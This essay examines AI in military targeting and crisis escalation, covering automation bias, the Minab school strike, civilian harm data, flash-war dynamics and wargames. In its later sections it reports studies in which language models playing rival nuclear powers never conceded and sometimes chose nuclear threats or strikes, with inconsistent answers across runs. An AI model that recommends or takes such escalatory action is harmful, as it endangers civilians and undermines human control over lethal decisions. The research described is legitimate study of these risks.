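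More strikes also mean more errors. If 5% of strikes hit the wrong target, a force that carries out 20 strikes a day will make an average of one such error a day, and a force that carries out 200 will make ten. Advocates can answer that correct strikes also rise tenfold, which is a good answer as long as the later targets are as valuable as the first ones and checking keeps pace. But ten analysts working eight-hour shifts could spend four hours on each of 20 targets and only 24 minutes on each of 200. Unless the force adds analysts or finds a reliable way to automate their checks, the error rate itself will probably rise.

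### Human approval in Iraq and Gaza

A person who formally approves each strike may contribute very little if they accept the machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. A well-known case involved the American Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at radars. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

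The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed too. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed to the number of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone. The board wanted operators to have more control.

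Automation bias varies between people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with AI help. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The subjects were members of the public and no lives were at stake, but the result gives armies some reason to expect that training would reduce the bias.

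Israel's war in Gaza raised the problem on a much larger scale. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), Lindsay classes the Israeli programs Lavender and Gospel as decision-support systems. Gospel recommended buildings to attack, and Lavender helped identify people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine*. They said Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that a check of several hundred cases had found it about 90% accurate. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was that the target was male.

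If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. Abraham's sources also said that early in the war the army permitted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, a limit presumably set by people rather than software. A strike could therefore kill many civilians even when Lavender had identified the target correctly.

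The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify or predict who was a militant. It said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful, and officers assessed the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the officers behind the account were anonymous and the military has not opened its targeting records. If their account is accurate, the large time savings came mostly from people choosing to check targets less, which the long list of targets encouraged.

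### What happened at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. O'Connor later put the number of children killed at about 120.

Most public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials. They told The New York Times (2026) in March that Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base, and the agency's records still labelled it a military target. Satellite images showed that the building had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and had since gained play areas. Investigators considered whether AI was at fault, but officials thought that unlikely and blamed human error.

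In July, Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, cited sources who said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) notes that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's own target-development platform. Another official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

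The Pentagon has published much less. It announced an investigation in March and told CNN in July that it was continuing. The Associated Press (2026) reported that, at the start of July, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released findings. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the findings would not be published until after the 3 November election at the earliest. They were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

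On the present evidence, Minab is a much better example of the second and third premises than of AI choosing the wrong target. The data were bad, software flagged the problem, and commanders reportedly decided that checking was not worth the delay. Better prediction would not have helped, because they had already decided to ignore the warning.

### More strikes in Somalia

In a study of Somalia that Shabibi wrote and published with the news site The Intercept in November 2026, Airwars tried to measure whether AI targeting reduced civilian harm. It compared its records of alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilian deaths from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The share of strikes in which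 Airwars recorded civilian casualties rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

The increase in strikes alone would account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, because 153 strikes at the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so reflect a higher death rate per strike.

The figures cannot show that Maven caused either change. The Pentagon doesn't disclose which strikes used AI. In March 2017 President Trump also loosened the rules for Somalia, which had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and lower-level commanders gained the power to approve attacks. The looser rules applied for all of the later period but only about nine months of the earlier one. The casualty counts are also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian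 casualties in more than a decade of operations.

Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. Early Maven was also a much cruder image-recognition system than the software of 2026. Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that better detection automatically makes a war more precise, because commanders may use better detection to strike more often.

### What a person must judge before a strike

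The law of war limits how far commanders can accept such errors. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must assume that the person is. They must also call off an attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept many of its rules as customary law.

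The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop these rules, holds that the duties fall on people and that software may inform their legal judgments but not replace them. In practice, the person approving a strike needs to know where the information came from, how old it is, who else is likely to be near the target and what the attack would achieve. They also need enough time and the authority to refuse. A 20-second check of a name would rarely allow all this. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval might not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

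Legal scholars disagree about how much of the judgment people can make beforehand. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who taught at the US Naval War College, argued in 2013 that commanders could set conservative limits on civilian harm in advance and let a weapon operate within them. Marco Sassòli, a Swiss professor of international law, argued in 2014 that the military advantage of a strike keeps changing with the commander's plans and the enemy's moves, so a machine would need constant updating to weigh it against civilian harm.

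Sam White of the US Army War College takes up the second idea. White (2026) thinks armies are already moving towards systems that act once a prediction passes a set level of confidence, and cites missile defences such as Iron Dome. White wants commanders to set that level before the fighting starts, requiring near certainty in an unclear crisis and less when missiles are incoming and a delay could be fatal. White also proposes that specialist teams try to fool the army's own AI, that staffs face random tests in which they reconstruct the reasoning behind a machine's plan, and that systems default to restraint when uncertain. More broadly, White fears that two such systems could together set off a war.

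The threshold formula helps explain the proposal's appeal. A commander who requires 90% confidence is in effect judging a wrong strike to be nine times as bad as a correct one is good, and can make that judgment calmly, with lawyers present. But the confidence score has to be accurate. A program that relied on the old records at Minab could have been very confident that the school was a naval building. The harm from an error can also change overnight, for instance if refugees move into a district, so somebody has to keep revising the limits.

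### How much of the argument survives?

The most obvious reply is that people make terrible mistakes without AI. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Some of them reported that it was descending, while the ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that it was climbing. The Navy's investigation found that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and that stress had led crew members to distort what they saw. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times compares that error to Minab.

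The *Vincennes* case is a problem for anyone who treats human judgment as a reliable safeguard. Software that flagged the contradiction between the crew's reports and the radar might have saved the airliner. But the crew's error was in predicting what the aircraft was and would do, and Goldfarb and Lindsay already expect machines to predict well when the data are good. The case supports using AI to check people under pressure, not giving them less time to decide.

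A related reply is that speed can give people more time to think. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that an Air Force general credited AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot can use those minutes to turn away from the threat. Likewise, a staff that gets a draft plan in one minute instead of 19 could spend the other 18 questioning it.

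Whether the time AI saves leads to better judgment depends on an army's commanders. At Minab, commanders reportedly gave up checks to gain speed. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database, while building an AI assistant to speed up the work. An army that expected the saved time to improve its judgment would be hiring such staff.

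The first premise has held up worst, at least if it means that AI can only predict. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about the machine learning of 2020, while the agents of late 2026 plan and carry out tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Air Force Times reported that in Iran, the version of Maven that included Anthropic's model Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Ranking targets by importance comes close to judgment. Calling it a prediction of what a commander would want stretches the word "prediction" to cover most of what staff officers do.

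The claim that war always lacks good data is also too broad. Ukraine's Delta system gives its users plentiful, recent data about a front that has moved slowly for years. The claim is strongest on the first day of a war, or against an enemy who has just changed methods, because old records are most misleading then.

The second premise is the strongest because it doesn't depend on what software can do. Even if a program could weigh civilian deaths against military gains as well as any general, somebody with legal authority would still have to decide how much each should count and answer for the result. A government that leaves that choice to the program's defaults has still chosen a value for *C*, without knowing what it is. The conclusion that people will become more important is less secure. AI may well take over much of the detailed work of judgment, leaving fewer people to make choices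 that each affect many more strikes.

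## How faster decisions could cause escalation that neither side wants

If both sides decide faster, each has less time to work out what the other meant by a move, and a clash could grow before either government can stop it. Strategists call escalation inadvertent when it results from deliberate acts whose effect on the opponent nobody foresaw. They call a crisis stable when neither side would gain by striking first.

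AI could make a crisis less stable in two ways. Machines might react to each other faster than people can intervene. Or people who are still in charge might strike first, or hand decisions to machines, because they fear a quick defeat. These dangers need different remedies, because requiring a person to approve every strike would slow escalation between machines but do little to restrain a frightened leader.

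### Machines reacting to machines

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned of a "flash war" in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). The name comes from the "flash crash" in the American share market on 6 May 2010. A large trader began selling futures contracts tied to a share index, and high-frequency trading programs passed the contracts rapidly back and forth as prices fell. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* puts the market losses at about $1 trillion and says human investors worsened the fall by selling too. According to the American regulators' joint report, the futures began to recover after the exchange's software halted trading in them for five seconds. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which pause trading when a price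 moves too fast.

Armies have no equivalent of a stock exchange, which can halt all trading at once, and a commander who pauses alone may be attacked while waiting. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article proposes creating a circuit breaker by treaty. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too fast, automated systems on both sides would pause or scale back their attacks while surveillance continued. The article concedes that an aggressor might stay just below the threshold. It would also be hard to check that an enemy had installed the software.

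The danger depends on how strongly each side responds to the other, as well as how quickly. Suppose each response is *k* times as strong as the last, and people need 10 minutes to understand what is happening and step in. If the machines respond every 10 seconds, they will respond 60 times before anyone intervenes, and the fighting will end up *k*⁶⁰ times as intense as it began. The table shows the result for different values of *k* and response speeds.

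| | A response every 5 minutes | Every 20 seconds | Every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***k* = 1.1** | 1.2 times | 17 times | about 300 times |
| ***k* = 1.05** | 1.1 times | 4 times | 19 times |
| ***k* = 0.9** | 0.8 times | 0.04 times | 0.002 times |

Speed magnifies the effect of whatever response rule the machines follow. If each response is slightly stronger than the last, fast machines quickly turn a skirmish into a battle, but if each is slightly weaker, they end the skirmish sooner than people would. If *k* is the strength of each response relative to the previous one, lowering *k* from 1.1 to 1.05 slows escalation about as much as doubling the machines' response time, so the rule deserves as much attention as the speed.

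One side can sometimes de-escalate the exchange by itself. If one army answers each move with 1.2 times the force and the other with 0.8 times, the force used falls by 4% with every pair of moves. But the restrained army must keep responding with less force than it faces, which few governments would accept for long.

Physical limits slow real fighting. Armies run out of missiles, and a missile takes minutes to arrive however quickly software launches it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre expected that combat would take decades to become too fast for people, and thought cyber operations would adopt AI fastest because logistics do not slow them down. A fast clash between computer networks could still start a slower and deadlier physical conflict. For example, if an automated intrusion reached the systems that carry a country's nuclear orders, the country's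 leaders might think the attacker was preparing a first strike.

### The fear of losing quickly

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who tested automation bias with Lauren Kahn, is more concerned with how speed affects leaders. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner, as well as victory. A government that expects to lose its air force and headquarters within hours has a reason to attack before that happens.

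*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) applies this to nuclear weapons. A state that fears sudden defeat may adopt launch on warning, firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Or it may choose pre-delegation, which gives lower-level commanders advance authority to fire in case an attack kills the leaders or cuts them off. Both policies make it harder to disarm the state by surprise, but also make it more likely that a faulty sensor or one officer's mistake starts a nuclear war.

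This pressure existed before AI. In 1914 Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could fully mobilise, so Russian mobilisation gave German generals a reason to press for war at once. Historians still dispute how much these mobilisation timetables mattered. Horowitz also gives two reasons why AI might add little to the pressure: nuclear powers already plan for conventional wars that go badly, and leaders are usually reluctant to give up control over escalation.

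A race for speed could weaken that reluctance. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if competitors used "Terminators" that made faster decisions, even if they were bad ones. Writers on AI safety worry that it would copy them. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argued in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that competition can push each side to take risks it would reject if it could trust the other to hold back.

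Suppose two governments each decide whether to keep requiring human approval for strikes. If both keep it, each scores 3, and if both drop it, each scores 2. If only one drops it, that government scores 4 and its rival scores 1. Each government gains a point by dropping approval, whatever its rival does, so both drop it and end up worse off, with 2 points each instead of 3.

These made-up scores are based on the assumption that the faster force gains even if its decisions are worse. If poorly supervised weapons hit so many friendly troops that a government scored only 2.5 for being the only one to drop approval, each government would do better to keep approval, as long as it trusted the other to keep it too. That trust would be hard to build. Scharre told Rodriguez that rivals can count each other's aircraft and tanks but have no good way to compare their algorithms.

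### A wargame and an experiment

In 2020, Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND published a study based on a wargame about these risks. The game imagined a future in which China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalls that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone much caring. Instead, the fighting spread until it killed people, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

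The players had changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. Those settings also determined what the weapons would do next, and Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. RAND attributes the inadvertent escalation to the systems' speed, and suggests that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

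The game shows that people can set up such a chain of events without meaning to, but it doesn't show how likely that is. The result may depend heavily on the scenario, the players or the designers' assumptions about how future weapons would behave. Without a matching game with slower weapons, nobody can tell whether the same players would have escalated anyway. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games.

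A later experiment found no sign that a rival's AI makes people escalate more. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience handled a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups and varied only what each group knew about the rival's AI. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and most players in both groups combined diplomacy or economic pressure with military moves.

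This is weak evidence against a flash war. With only 29 players, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The organisers had also scripted the rival's moves, so no machines were reacting to each other. Still, the experiment suggests that experienced people don't panic merely because the other side has AI. Players who knew less about the rival's AI sought more diplomatic contact.

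### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models let researchers run many more war games, and armies may eventually use the same models as advisers. Kenneth Payne of King's College London has long argued that AI will reason differently about strategy than humans do. He believes machines lack the body and emotions that shape human judgment in war, which could make them better strategists in some ways and worse in others.

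In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Over 21 games and 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

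GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six open-ended games (17%) and in every game with a deadline. The sample is small, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, such as a struggle for a regime's survival, so the stakes may partly explain the change.

GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action that a random accident built into the game raised to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately.

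These deadlines limited the number of turns and did not force the models to think faster, so the result is closer to the fear of imminent defeat that Horowitz describes than to Scharre's flash war. A player about to lose on the final turn gains nothing by waiting, and people might also gamble in that position.

Small changes to a game can greatly alter how the models behave. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that models avoided war in a border crisis, even after one side gained new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side's instructions were to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game also let players write their own moves, so they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

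Rewording a prompt can reduce escalation by a language model, but it is not a dependable safeguard. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reduced a small model's average escalation score by 57% with a short instruction to think about de-escalation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a game it was already winning against an opponent that could not retaliate. The model launched a nuclear strike in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. But five of the nine models that Touchent tested launched in most runs whatever the language.

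The largest study is less alarming about nuclear use, but raises doubts about consistency. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose to use the weapons in more than 2% of its answers.

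The researchers asked each question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of them the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that asked only once could easily mistake a chance answer for the model's consistent advice. The researchers had set the models' randomness fairly high, so an army might get more consistent answers by lowering it. But that would not make the advice sound, since Gemini, the most consistent model on these questions, also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

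Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared older models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Neither Payne's games nor the benchmark shows what a human staff would do with such advice. Officers might reject a reckless plan at once, or accept it because it arrived quickly and sounded confident.

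### Nuclear warning and command

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz thinks a nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system, though Petrov's superiors would still have had to believe the warning and decide to retaliate.

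A calculation shows why Petrov's doubt was reasonable. Suppose a system detects every real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. An alarm is then about 99% likely to be false. If a severe crisis raises the chance of attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. Somebody has to judge which situation applies, because the sensors cannot detect that.

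It is hard to train AI to make that judgment because there are no past nuclear attacks to learn from. Developers would have to rely on simulated data, and an enemy might find ways to deceive the system. Scharre gave Rodriguez the example of VRYAN, a Soviet program meant to predict a surprise American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. The KGB judged its agents by the information they brought in, so the agents filled the system with worthless reports.

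There is also a reasonable case for some automation. Software that recognises a launch sooner gives leaders more time to think, and it doesn't get tired. According to most accounts, Perimeter, the Soviet system for ensuring retaliation, would pass on authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the general staff. This may have given leaders who trusted it less reason to fire on a doubtful warning, since retaliation would follow even if they died. But a false detection combined with a communications failure could have been catastrophic.

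The pressure on a government to hurry depends heavily on whether it expects its nuclear weapons to survive an attack. If it does, it can wait to find out whether a warning is true. Horowitz therefore expects states with secure forces to be more cautious about automation, and thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would find it more tempting. This is a strong argument against the fear of a nuclear flash war between the largest powers, as long as their leaders remain confident that their weapons would survive. Better AI for tracking submarines and mobile launchers could weaken that confidence and increase the pressure to hurry, even if an attack would still fail.

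### What governments have agreed

Governments have agreed more on human control than on speed. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some such commitment, and Israel and North Korea have not.

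The United States and China went further in 2026, at least in words. In September they agreed to open a line of communication on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

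The United States, China and Russia also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. But EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026) reports that their declaration set no timetable for the talks and contained no new arms-control agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the same day.

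None of these commitments limits how fast a military may decide or strike. A president could approve a campaign once, then leave software to recommend thousands of targets. The war on Iran would apparently have met the standard Bessent described, despite the pace of its opening strikes, because people ordered the operation.

Scharre finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but doesn't know how governments could make one work. Horowitz suggests a more modest agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Rivals would share information about how they deploy such systems, so each would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Sharing this information could lead to a milder response to an accident without slowing the systems down, but officers would still need enough time to contact the other side before their own systems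 fired back.
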